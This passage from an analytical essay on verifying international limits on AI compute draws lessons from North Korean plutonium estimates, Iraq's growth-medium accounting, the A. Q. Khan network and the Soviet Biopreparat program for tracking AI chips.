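Albright's upper estimate starts from a long shutdown of the main reactor in 1989. The US defense secretary had publicly said that it lasted 100 days, but another official later put it closer to 70. In that time, Albright reckons, the operators could have removed between half the fuel and all of it, or 25 to 50 tonnes. The isotope ratios implied about 0.285 kilograms of plutonium per tonne:

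$$25 \times 0.285 \approx 7 \text{ kg}, \qquad 50 \times 0.285 \approx 14 \text{ kg}.$$

After a 10 per cent loss in processing, this gives 6 to 13 kilograms of plutonium, enough for one or perhaps two weapons. But the range depends heavily on whether North Korea had one or two refuelling machines in 1989, which outsiders did not know. It also assumes that North Korea removed much of the fuel during the shutdown, while North Korea insisted that almost all of the original fuel was still in the reactor. The possible total therefore ranged from about 0.1 to 13 kilograms. Albright warns that estimates near the top may be too high, because no analyst wanted to underestimate North Korea's plutonium.

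Inspecting the waste could have narrowed the range, since reprocessing more fuel produces more waste. The IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites at Yongbyon, but North Korea refused and in March 1993 announced it was leaving the NPT.

The fuel in the reactor could also have provided evidence. Inspectors could have tested rods from known positions to learn whether they had been there since 1986. But when North Korea unloaded the reactor in the spring of 1994, it did not let inspectors choose any rods. It offered them samples from the storage pond instead, from which they could not have told where in the reactor a rod had been. The IAEA told the UN Security Council that this had "seriously eroded" its ability to determine whether North Korea had diverted plutonium in the past.

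This was still a much better result than the IAEA had achieved in Iraq before 1991, and inspectors found the first signs that the declaration was incomplete after only two months. But this depended on access to the building where the undeclared work had taken place. North Korea may have granted that access because it did not know how much inspectors could learn from a swipe sample, and a state that knew would have reason to be more careful.

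### Iraq's growth medium

Until 1995 Iraq said it had never had a biological weapons program, only a military research project with ten staff. It admitted that in 1988 it had imported a very large quantity of growth medium, a mixture of nutrients for growing bacteria, but said this was for hospital laboratories. Hospitals use small amounts of medium to diagnose infections, while a weapons program needs it in bulk.

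UNSCOM drew up a balance. The principle is the same as in nuclear accounting, where "material unaccounted for" means the difference between what the books show and what inspectors find. UNSCOM's figures, in a United Nations (1995) report, work out as follows:

$$\underbrace{39}_{\text{imports}} - \underbrace{0}_{\text{documented use}} - \underbrace{22}_{\text{remaining stock}} = 17 \text{ tonnes unaccounted for}.$$

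The figure is zero because Iraq could not document any use. Iraq said it had sent the missing 17 tonnes to hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed all of it, along with the paperwork, after the Gulf War. It had earlier shown documents to UNSCOM to support part of this story, but then admitted it had "recreated" them.

Hospital use could account for little of the missing media. Iraq said its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms of such media a year, or at most 1.4 tonnes from 1988 to 1994, which would still leave more than 15 tonnes missing. At that rate, 39 tonnes would have lasted about two centuries, but the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five years.

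Other details counted against Iraq's story. The medium came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, although hospitals normally buy packs of a kilogram or less because it spoils quickly once opened. The shipment did not include the types that hospitals use most. Iraq also said that none of the missing medium had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. It had not tried to resupply the hospitals that supposedly lost theirs, although it had tonnes of the same medium in storage.

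UNSCOM also looked for evidence outside Iraq. In December 1994 it wrote to several governments to ask about sales of biological materials, according to the news agency JTA. Israel reportedly gave it papers showing that Oxoid, a British company, had sold Iraq 10 tons of growth medium. Unlike hospital records, which Iraq could forge, a foreign supplier's records were outside its control.

On 1 July 1995, UNSCOM head Rolf Ekeus announced that Iraq had provided information on the missing 17 tonnes of growth medium (Down To Earth, *Unveiling the horrors*, 1995). Iraq later declared that it had bought the medium to produce biological weapons agents, some of them at a plant it had presented as an animal-feed factory.

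Even after this admission, Iraq's account was incomplete. UNMOVIC (2003), the commission that replaced UNSCOM, put total imports at about 43 tonnes. The overall figures balanced to within a few per cent, but UNMOVIC found that Iraq had not adequately accounted for two of the ingredients. Iraq said that some of a third had been lost or stolen, and UNMOVIC calculated that less than that quantity would have been enough to make 7,000 litres of undeclared anthrax. The amount needed was within the margin of error, and UNMOVIC thought further questions to Iraq were unlikely to make the figure more precise.

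The disarmament work itself caused part of the uncertainty, because about 1.4 tonnes of the medium destroyed under UNSCOM's supervision consisted of unidentified ingredients. The Project on Defense Alternatives, summarising the inspectors' final reports, reports that the inspectors never verified what happened to about 2.2 tonnes of medium, or roughly 5 per cent of the imports.

A gap in a country's accounts does not prove that it has a hidden stockpile. The Iraq Survey Group searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion and found no stockpile of biological weapons. Iraq had lied for years about its bacterial growth medium, and by then its accounts might not have balanced even if it had told the whole truth.

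### Counting chips from records

An accelerator used for a year on a prohibited training run would carry no physical trace comparable to the americium that shows when plutonium was separated. Designers could build protected logs into future chips, but chips already sold would lack them. Inspectors checking a baseline declaration of chips would therefore have to rely on production, sales and shipping records, much as UNSCOM did with Iraq's growth medium.

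Inspectors of AI compute would have an easier task in some ways. They could count accelerators individually, avoiding the errors that come with measuring tonnes of powder. Few factories make advanced accelerators, so total production should be easier to establish.

A state could still use Iraq's excuse, because chips fail and owners throw them away. It could say that it had scrapped 50,000 accelerators and lost the paperwork. To prevent this, an agreement could require owners to keep failed chips until inspectors have counted them, and could treat any missing chips as still in use.

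The records would also have to come from someone the state doesn't control. When Nvidia sells accelerators to a Chinese company, sales records exist outside China. But if Huawei designs a chip and SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, produces it for a Chinese buyer, all three companies answer to the same government. China would have a similar problem verifying Nvidia's sales to American buyers, though TSMC in Taiwan would have its own production figures. It would be best to collect and copy such records before negotiations begin, when a government has less reason to alter them.

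### From 4.5 million chips to one million

Epoch AI's count, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite, is a first attempt at such a balance. Epoch could not trace about 4.5 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a particular company.

Koopmanschap and Barten then say that much of this remainder "can likely also be traced", which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. They give no calculation for the step, which depends on several assumptions.

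The biggest assumption is that investigators could trace another 3.5 million chips, or 78 per cent of the remainder. Epoch traced the same share of the world total, but the remainder consists of chips it could not assign to a particular company. Inspectors with access to private sales records might well do better than researchers using public sources. Still, the figure of one million untraced chips rests on a judgement about how much inspectors would find, and it would be a mistake to quote it as a count.

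The estimate also depends on the production total being correct. If Epoch missed some of a factory's output, those chips are missing from the remainder. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics chips out of their analysis, so the balance would not show a cluster that a state built from them.

The weakest assumption seems to be that a chip with a known owner is accounted for. UNSCOM monitored the store that held Iraq's 22 tonnes of medium. By contrast, Epoch has a company name but no confirmed location for most of the 15.7 million chips it traced. A separate Epoch survey, which looked only for large sites, found the facilities housing only about 3 million chips, or 15 per cent of the world total. A company working with its government could move accelerators to a secret data centre, and they would still count as traced. Similarly, knowing that 1.12 million of the remaining chips belong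 to China is of limited use to inspectors trying to locate them within the country.

However, a million may be too high for the number of untraced chips that one state could put in a hidden cluster, because a single state is unlikely to have gathered all the untraced chips in the world and some of them have probably failed. The figure also leaves out chips that a known owner might hide.

### Plan A's 98.5 per cent

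The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. In July 2026 it published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to control AI chips jointly. Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed some of the plan's text, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the project expects the two countries to locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. He argues that most chips are in data centres too large to hide easily, and that investigators could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

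The table uses the same base of 20.2 million chips for all the estimates. Plan A's agreement would begin later, when there will be more chips, so its row is only an illustration.

| | Chips | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Traced to an owning company | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Housed in an identified facility | about 3 million | 15% |
| Unaccounted for, by Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate | about 1 million | about 5% |
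| Not located, by Plan A's estimate | about 0.3 million | 1.5% |

The last two estimates can both be right. Koopmanschap and Barten base theirs on what researchers can learn from public sources today, while Plan A assumes two governments that have agreed to find the chips and can send auditors into each other's companies. Plan A treats the missing 1.5 per cent as the most that a dishonest government could hide.

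A target of 98.5 per cent is demanding by the standards of Iraq. More than a decade after UN inspections began, and despite the inspectors' unusually wide powers, UNMOVIC could account for Iraq's growth medium only to within a few per cent. Chips are easier to count than powder, so the target may be achievable, but the experience in Iraq gives no reason to assume it is.

Alexander applies the 1.5 per cent figure to two different totals, first all existing chips and then China's alone. On today's count, 1.5 per cent of the world total is about 300,000 chips, while 1.5 per cent of the 1.12 million attributed to China is about 17,000. If nearly all the missing chips were in China, investigators could locate 98.5 per cent of the world's chips and still miss more than a quarter of China's.

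Either 17,000 or 300,000 hidden chips would be far too many under Scher and colleagues' draft. If the 17,000 chips performed like H100s and worked together at the efficiency assumed earlier, they would reach the prohibited level of training in about 33 hours. Under the highest threshold that Baker and colleagues consider, 17,000 hidden chips would be too few to matter, but 300,000 could be a serious violation. The AI Futures Project calculates that a state would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from the hidden 1.5 per cent, though this estimate depends partly on how quickly old chips lose their value.

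## Procurement networks and the case of A. Q. Khan

Iraq's false account of its growth medium began to fail when inspectors obtained a foreign supplier's records. To avoid this, a state has to buy abroad without leaving records that point back to it. It can do so through a procurement network, which is a standing group of buyers, intermediaries and front companies that obtains controlled goods for a program while hiding who will use them. A front company appears to trade on its own behalf but buys for someone else.

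Customs officers can stop a one-off smuggling attempt by seizing the shipment, but a procurement network can order the same goods again from another supplier or send them by another route. Networks also differ from open purchases of dual-use goods, in which the buyer gives its real name, states a permitted purpose and often receives an export licence. Most secret weapons programs have mixed these methods. A buyer may order a machine tool openly and use a front company to buy special steel in the same month.

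### From Almelo to Dubai

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, ran the best-known network of this kind. From 1972 he worked in Amsterdam for a subcontractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and German consortium that enriches uranium with centrifuges. In 1974 he spent about two weeks at Urenco's plant in Almelo, where he translated German documents on its newest machines. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with design information for two types of centrifuge. He also knew which companies made the parts, which was probably just as useful. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted him in his absence of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the authorities had not properly served the summons.

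At first the network bought for Pakistan, which had not joined the NPT. Its agents went to Urenco's suppliers, and one Dutch company sold them more than 6,000 steel tubes. Export lists at the time named complete enrichment equipment but left out many of the components, so much of this trade was legal.

In the second half of the 1980s, Khan began to sell as well as buy, using many of the same middlemen. Iran was the first known customer. Its representatives met members of the network in Dubai in 1987 and bought drawings and sample parts for the older P-1 centrifuge. In the mid-1990s Iran bought parts for about 500 more P-1s and drawings of the more advanced P-2. North Korea received nearly two dozen centrifuges of both types, according to the 2006 memoir of Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's president. Libya took delivery of 20 complete P-1s and parts for another 200 in 1997, and later ordered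 10,000 machines based on the P-2. It also received nuclear weapon design documents.

A centrifuge of this type has roughly 100 components, so Libya's order called for about a million parts. No single supplier could have made them all without learning what they were for. The network divided the work among several countries, with piping from South Africa and motors and electronics from Turkey. The Malaysian company Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE) made precision metal parts at a factory near Kuala Lumpur.

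The Malaysian police described SCOPE's role in a February 2004 report. Khan's main associate in Dubai, the Sri Lankan businessman B. S. A. Tahir, had arranged a contract worth 13 million ringgit, then about $3.4 million, for 14 types of part. A Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, supervised production. The company said it believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. That may well be true, since its staff saw only 14 of the 100 or so types of part, and the customer named on the order was a trading company in Dubai.

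Khan's network used Dubai as its hub for transshipment, which means unloading goods at an intermediate port and sending them on, often with new papers. Dubai's port handled a vast legitimate re-export trade, foreigners could easily set up companies in its free zones, and the United Arab Emirates had no comprehensive export control law until 2007. A Malaysian customs officer would see an ordinary sale of metal parts to Dubai. The papers for the next leg would list a Dubai company as the sender, with nothing to connect the goods to Malaysia.

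### The *BBC China*

British and American intelligence already knew much about the network by the time SCOPE's parts were on their way. According to the Butler review, a British inquiry into intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, the government's Joint Intelligence Committee had signs by April 2000 that enrichment equipment was going to a customer in the Middle East, probably Libya. By July 2002 the committee had concluded that Khan was running the network through associates in Dubai and had set up production in Malaysia.

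According to the Malaysian police, SCOPE sent four consignments between December 2002 and August 2003. In early October 2003, American and British officials had the German owners of the *BBC China*, a cargo ship sailing from Dubai to Libya, divert it to the Italian port of Taranto. Inspectors there removed five containers of centrifuge parts, listed in the ship's papers as used machinery. Tinner later told Swiss television that he had tipped off American intelligence about the delivery.

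Even this search missed part of Libya's order. According to the Malaysian police report, the ship sailed on to Libya with a consignment of Turkish components still aboard, although the officials who stopped it knew the ship, the route and the cargo they wanted.

The Butler review describes a dilemma that helps explain why governments waited so long to act against Khan's network. Seizing a shipment early would have stopped that shipment but warned the rest of the network, whose members could then have moved their workshops and changed their companies. Waiting let the agencies identify more suppliers and customers. The agencies also had to protect their informants and, because Khan was a national hero in Pakistan, make a case that the country could not dismiss.

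Politics had delayed action against Khan much earlier. Ruud Lubbers, a Dutch minister in 1975 and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had twice asked the Netherlands not to arrest Khan, so the agency could keep following him. The United States needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan in the 1980s, and again against al-Qaeda after September 2001.

The strategy eventually broke up the network. Libya gave up its program in December 2003, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. Musharraf pardoned him the next day, and Pakistan never allowed foreign investigators to question him directly. But the delay did serious damage. By the time the network collapsed, Iran already had its drawings, and at least three of SCOPE's four consignments had probably reached their destination. British and American officials did not approach the Malaysian police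 until November 2003, more than a year after London had learned of production there.

An inspectorate for AI compute that learned of a smuggling route would also have to choose between watching it and shutting it down, with less time to decide. After six years of buying, Libya had not enriched any significant amount of uranium, partly because the bulk deliveries of centrifuge parts did not include rotors, the fast-spinning cylinders inside each machine. But a smuggled accelerator works as soon as it is plugged in. The case for watching a chip network for several years is therefore weaker, unless the watchers can find out where the chips end up.

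### Iraq's state-run purchasing

In the 1980s, Iraq bought only for itself, and officials in Baghdad directed the purchasing. They used intermediaries too, but much of the buying was surprisingly open. Iraq was at war with Iran for most of the decade, many Western governments preferred it to Iran, and it had oil revenue and credit to spend.

In 1987 Iraq took control of Matrix Churchill, a British maker of computer-controlled machine tools, through a chain of companies that led back to Baghdad. These tools can make car parts or artillery shells, and the company applied for and received export licences. In Germany, a firm called H+H Metalform sold Iraq machines for shaping thin-walled metal cylinders and put it in touch with former centrifuge specialists. Karl-Heinz Schaab, a German engineer, sold Iraq secret centrifuge drawings and was later convicted of treason. These purchases mainly supplied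 Iraq's centrifuge program, not its calutron plants.

Secrecy explains only part of Iraq's success. Managers at Matrix Churchill were telling British intelligence that the company's machine tools were going to arms factories. But in December 1988, ministers relaxed the guidelines for exports to Iraq without telling Parliament, as Sir Richard Scott's official inquiry established in 1996. They wanted the trade and did not want to expose their informants.

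Export controls therefore failed for different reasons in the two cases. Khan's suppliers often did not know who the customer was, whereas exporting governments knew they were dealing with Iraq, had good reason to suspect how the goods would be used, and still let many of the sales proceed. Better tracking would have helped against Khan but done little about Iraq's licensed purchases. A chip agreement would have the same weakness if the governments that policed exports also profited from them.

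### Few firms can make the key inputs

The argument that chips are easier to police than centrifuges starts with the number of suppliers. Khan could choose among hundreds of competent metalworking firms. For advanced accelerators, Koopmanschap and Barten list a handful:

- ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on silicon.
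- TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors. It also dominates the packaging that joins a processor to its memory, and no alternative operates at a comparable scale.
- SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the only producers of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

Koopmanschap and Barten propose a three-part regime that relies on this concentration. Inspectors would follow every new accelerator from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Governments would refuse transfers of chips or chip-making equipment outside the regime unless the buyer could justify an exception. Any factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop production. They consider this technically sufficient today because governments could, in the worst case, halt all production.

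China's chip industry is the main difficulty for this premise. Export controls have kept EUV machines out of the country, but SMIC makes Huawei's accelerators with older lithography machines by exposing each layer several times. This costs more and wastes more silicon, but it still yields usable AI chips. Chinese companies are also developing their own high-bandwidth memory.

Concentrated chip production lets outsiders refuse to supply a country that cheats, though this power shrinks as China makes more accelerators on its own. It also lets inspectors count output at a small number of factories. That would still be possible in China, which has few plants able to make such chips, but only if the government admitted the inspectors. The premise therefore holds reasonably well for an agreement that includes China, but much less well for one directed against it.

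Even when there are only a few factories, they also may not know who their customers are. The United States had barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei, but in October 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei accelerator and found a TSMC processor inside. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order appeared to match the processor. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, later estimated that Huawei had obtained more than two million of these processors.

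That estimate comes from outsiders and could be well off. Even so, the episode resembles SCOPE's position more closely than the argument from concentration suggests. TSMC made what a customer ordered, and the goods ended up with someone else, even though TSMC is the narrowest point in the supply chain. It could count every processor it made, but counting them would not reveal who the customer was buying for.

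### No workshop can copy them

SCOPE needed only a drawing, good machine tools and a capable supervisor to make centrifuge parts. A stolen chip design, by contrast, is of little use without a fabrication plant, or fab, which costs billions of dollars and depends on equipment that very few companies can build and service. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could build a covert fab for frontier AI chips today because it would be too large and complex.

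This is the strongest of the three premises. It rules out Khan's method of spreading production among small firms in countries with weak controls. But it proves less about a state with its own semiconductor industry. China might be able to understate the output of a known fab (a false declaration) or move some of that output to a secret data centre (a diversion), and it wouldn't need a hidden workshop or a procurement network for either.

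The premise also weakens as algorithms improve. If a dangerous training run needs fewer or less advanced chips, a simpler fab that is easier to hide could make them. Koopmanschap and Barten accept this but reply that such a fab would still be larger than the hidden cluster it supplied, so inspectors would lose the ability to find clusters first. They are probably right, but this is only modestly reassuring, because a state could cheat with existing chips long before it needed a secret fab.

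### Each unit can be counted

Manufacturers can give each AI chip a serial number or a cryptographic identity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for data centres, for four reasons. Covert data centres may be hard to detect. Developers are learning to spread a training run over many sites, so several modest facilities can act as one. Chips are closer than buildings to the activity an agreement would regulate. And the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

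They describe two ways of keeping count. In the simpler one, inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to show that none leave. This could begin immediately, given access. In the other, the chip itself helps to prove where it is. A server at a known location sends it a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret number called a private key. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes time $t$, the chip's distance $d$ from the server is limited by

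$$d \le \frac{ct}{2}.$$

A chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of it. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. The chip's owner can delay the reply to make the chip appear more distant, but cannot speed it up. Using servers in several places would narrow the location further, though usually to a region rather than a building.

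The method fails if someone extracts the private key from the chip and installs it in another device in Singapore, which will then answer on time while the chip works elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart think the method probably needs better protection against tampering than chips now have. It also requires new chips or an additional processor beside the old ones. Most of the technical methods they review need years of research.

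The number of chips in use makes small losses hard to detect. Epoch AI estimated a total of 20.2 million frontier chips, so to catch a violation that needs 1,000 chips, a tracking system would have to detect the loss of about one chip in 20,000, while chips fail, owners replace them and servers change hands. This is still possible with good records, because inspectors can trace each missing serial number to its last known owner. Without those records, they would know only how many chips were missing, as UNSCOM knew only how much of Iraq's growth medium was missing.

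The records usually end at resale. A manufacturer typically sells accelerators to a company that builds them into servers. A distributor may then sell the servers to a cloud provider in a third country, which can resell them or rent them out. Renting has no equivalent in Khan's business. A customer can use accelerators over the internet while they stay where their owner declared them, so location checks would not detect this use. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues restricted access to cloud computing from countries outside the agreement.

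### What chip smuggling shows

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and the results offer some evidence of how determined buyers obtain restricted chips. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China as proof that a concentrated supply chain has not made chips easy to control. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

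Individual chip-smuggling cases look like earlier procurement networks. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 accelerators. They alleged that workers in American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a nonexistent company. At about $31,000 a chip, the price implied by Scher and colleagues' figures, that sum would buy roughly 5,000 accelerators. If one buyer received them all and ran them together at the efficiency assumed earlier, they would pass that draft agreement's threshold for prohibited training in less than five days.

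This is strong evidence against the idea that a few manufacturers can control where chips go by choosing their first customers carefully. It is weaker evidence on whether chips can be tracked, because exporters relied mainly on a buyer's paperwork at the time of sale, the chips did not report their location, and no inspector in China was counting arrivals. The upper end of the 2025 estimate is at least 20 times its lower end, which suggests that nobody was keeping a count.

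An agreement that included China would also change the incentives. Beijing has no duty to enforce American export law, and a Chinese company that buys smuggled chips breaks no promise its government has made. Under an agreement, the same chips would be undeclared, and their discovery would embarrass the Chinese government. The American experience with export controls is a much better guide to countries that stayed outside an agreement than to those that joined.

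Most proposals for verifying compute limits pay little attention to this trade. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, six would track chip production, but only two include measures to detect illegal chip sales, and only two use financial intelligence to trace payments. In the Khan network, payments were one of the few links between a factory near Kuala Lumpur and a customer in Tripoli.

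### Are chips as traceable as nuclear material?

An essay in *Foreign Affairs* in September 2026, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval republished in Russian, disputes the analogy between nuclear weapons and AI. It argues that governments can track and account for nuclear material much more closely than the components of AI. States built nuclear weapons and still control them tightly, while private companies with strong commercial motives develop AI faster than governments regulate it. Nuclear technology also has relatively few uses compared with AI, which can be used in almost every industry.

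The essay is partly a reply to Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, who has proposed an arrangement modelled on the NPT in which only states with adequate domestic regulation would be allowed to possess powerful chips. The essay's other objection is that such proposals overstate what the nuclear regime achieved. American pressure stopped South Korea and Taiwan from building nuclear weapons, cost deterred Sweden and Switzerland, and the regime could do almost nothing about states, such as Pakistan, that were determined and able to withstand pressure.

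Part of the disagreement is about what needs tracing. *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a summary by the Romanian broadcaster Digi24, contrasts bomb material with AI models, which people can copy, transfer and adapt. That contrast is hard to dispute, and it is why advocates of chip tracking want to control hardware instead. But even an agreement that tracked every accelerator would not stop a state from running a stolen model on chips it was allowed to have.

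For chips themselves, the comparison is closer than the essay suggests, because small percentage errors in measuring bulk nuclear material can amount to large quantities. In a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1 per cent error is 80 kilograms, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. An inspector counting accelerators in a hall avoids this kind of error, provided the accelerators are real and the inspector can see all of them.

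The advantages of nuclear verification over chip verification are mostly institutional. Governments license the plants that handle nuclear material, operators must keep accounts, and the IAEA has checked those accounts for decades. Few people have a legitimate reason to own plutonium, so an unexplained kilogram is suspicious in itself, whereas a crate of servers could belong to any of thousands of businesses. Governments could build some of these institutions for chips by licensing resale and requiring owners to report transfers. They couldn't make accelerators rare or their owners few without giving up much of the commercial benefit.

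Nuclear material is also an odd benchmark for a dispute about procurement. Khan mainly sold equipment, and inspectors' accounts of uranium and plutonium did not expose his trade in centrifuge parts. AI chips resemble centrifuges more than uranium, since they produce what an agreement would limit. They are easier to trace than centrifuge parts because far fewer companies can make them and each chip arrives complete and identifiable. Tracking them well enough to support a limit of a few thousand chips would still require records of every resale, which no government now collects.

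## Civilian cover for prohibited weapons work

Tracking every chip would show its location but not its use. A state could therefore leave its equipment in plain view and use a cover story, claiming a permitted purpose for a site or activity whose real purpose is prohibited.

Some cover stories give a real building a false purpose. Iraq said its enrichment plant at Tarmiya made transformers, and the Soviet Union described an illegally placed radar as a space-tracking station. Such stories are fragile because anyone who knows the claimed industry can ask about its products and customers. Other cover stories rely on real civilian work that shares staff and equipment with the prohibited work. Visitors find real products and scientists who can discuss them honestly. To prove a violation, they have to show that the site has equipment or capacity the civilian work doesn't need.

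### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union used real civilian work to cover much of its biological weapons program. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces the program to a secret 1928 decree that put the army's chemical agency in charge and ordered the civilian health commissariat, which ran at least 35 institutions, to help. This early program used germs found in nature. In about 1972, the Soviet leadership began a second program to make germs better suited to war through genetic engineering. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, and the Soviet Union was one of its three official custodians.

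The documents behind the decision are still secret. Zilinskas thinks Soviet biologists were partly responsible, because their field had fallen far behind the West's and military money was a way to bring genetic engineering into the country. If so, some of the people involved really wanted better civilian science, which would have made the cover more convincing.

Biopreparat, founded in 1973, was nominally a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. *Biopreparat*, a profile by the Federation of American Scientists, reports that it had some forty research and production facilities, including a dozen major complexes, and that its staff was split about evenly between developing new weapons and working on cures and antidotes. Estimates of its peak workforce run to about 30,000. Accounts differ on which civilian ministry or agency it formally belonged to, but the military set its main tasks.

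The Ministry of Defence kept its own biological institutes at Kirov, Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk, and decided how the armed forces would use the weapons. Biopreparat's scientists did much of the research on new strains and ways to grow them in bulk. Some of its factories made ordinary products in peacetime and held reserve capacity for weapons, so a visitor could have toured a working plant without seeing prohibited production.

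Even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about the highest-level decisions. According to Zilinskas, its scientists learned some of what they knew from military colleagues, while working with them or in relaxed moments. Nearly all the public evidence comes from these civilian employees, so much less is known about the military half of the program.

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so nobody had the job of comparing Biopreparat's fermenters with its vaccine sales. From 1987 the parties exchanged some information about their biological laboratories each year, but no one checked it. Biopreparat's cover only had to convince foreign intelligence agencies and its own junior staff. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* says that the Soviet Union violated the convention for more than fifteen years, but that doesn't show the cover would have survived regular inspections.

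### What Western visitors saw in 1991

In 1990, after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, had defected, President Gorbachev invited American and British experts to visit. The governments first had to agree on which sites the team would see, how many people could come, how long they could stay, what they could record and which vaccinations they needed. The negotiations gave the Soviet authorities time to clean up the sites and prepare their *legenda*, or cover stories.

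The team visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories and some of the aerosol chambers, sealed rooms where researchers release germs into the air. At Koltsovo, in Siberia, technical staff said they were working on smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. The World Health Organization had authorised only two laboratories, in Atlanta and Moscow, to hold the virus. At Pasechnik's former institute in Leningrad, the hosts said specialised milling machines were for grinding salt.

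An aerosol chamber can help test a vaccine, and the convention allows research on defence against biological weapons, so the visitors couldn't prove a violation just by finding a chamber. Their case rested on the combination of evidence. Some chambers could withstand explosions, which a vaccine company would not normally need, and the institutes were very large for their stated civilian work. The visit left the Western experts more convinced that the program was offensive, but Moscow continued to deny it.

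The team knew what to look for because Pasechnik had described the sites. Without his description, they would have had far less reason to ask about a milling machine.

### Why the trilateral visits failed

Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, ordered an end to the offensive program in 1992 and publicly admitted that it had violated the convention. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on further visits, first to non-military sites and later to military ones. American and British teams visited more Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams visited American and British facilities.

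The visits to military sites never took place because Russia refused to open its military institutes. It also would not give a full account of the Soviet program or of the work it had inherited. Russia insisted on reciprocity, which was reasonable in principle but turned the talks into an argument about Western laboratories. Russian visitors saw a Pfizer plant in Indiana that the US government had built to make biological weapons in the Second World War. The plant now made drugs, which was awkward for governments that were asking Russia to explain dual-use buildings.

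The three governments also had no agreed way to resolve ambiguous findings. Visitors could point to a suspicious chamber and the hosts could give a civilian explanation, but nobody had the authority to rule on whether the explanation was true. Western leaders limited their pressure because they did not want to weaken Gorbachev and, later, Yeltsin.

FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of a book by Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas, calls the result "ambiguous and unsatisfactory". Outsiders still do not know what has happened inside the three military institutes. Zilinskas reports that under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials have gone back to saying that the Soviet program was purely defensive.

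### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

One of those institutes had caused the program's best-known accident. In April 1979, people in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began to die of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed illegally sold meat from infected animals. American agencies suspected a release from Compound 19, a military site in the city. Compound 19 was not a Biopreparat facility, so the tainted-meat story is an example of hiding an accident rather than of using a civilian business as cover.

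The story was credible because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock in the region and people can die from eating infected meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, was among the Western scientists who found it plausible in the 1980s. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team to the city to check it.

The KGB had taken the hospital records, but two local pathologists had kept tissue samples and notes from their autopsies. These showed severe damage to the lymph nodes in the chest, typical of inhaled anthrax. To learn where the victims had been when they were exposed, Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist on Meselson's team, then interviewed surviving patients and the families of the dead about their homes, jobs and daily movements.

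The team identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died. The researchers mapped where the patients had been during the day and found that most had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cows had died in villages farther along the same line, up to about 50 kilometres away. According to weather records, the wind had blown in that direction on Monday 2 April, shortly before people began to fall ill. Several patients had attended a course for military reservists that began that day inside the strip.

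If contaminated meat had caused the outbreak, cases would have depended on where people bought and ate it, which does not explain why the victims were in a line downwind of a military laboratory. In a 1994 article in *Science*, the team concluded that anthrax had escaped from the compound into the air. They estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram was released, but could not say what had caused the release.

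The map is weaker evidence of the work's purpose, because a defensive laboratory may also legally hold a gram of anthrax. In 1992 Yeltsin, who had been the regional Communist Party chief in 1979, supplied some of the missing evidence when he said that military work had caused the outbreak. The story blaming meat had lasted thirteen years, largely because the Soviet Union could keep independent investigators out of the city.

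### Al Hakam

In 1988, Iraq began building Al Hakam, a plant in the desert southwest of Baghdad, where it produced anthrax and botulinum toxin before the 1991 war. After the war, it had to hide this from UNSCOM inspectors in the country, so it told them the plant was for making single-cell protein, an animal feed made of dried microbes. Growing microbes for feed and growing them for weapons both require fermenters, nutrients and drying equipment, which made much of what inspectors saw consistent with the story.

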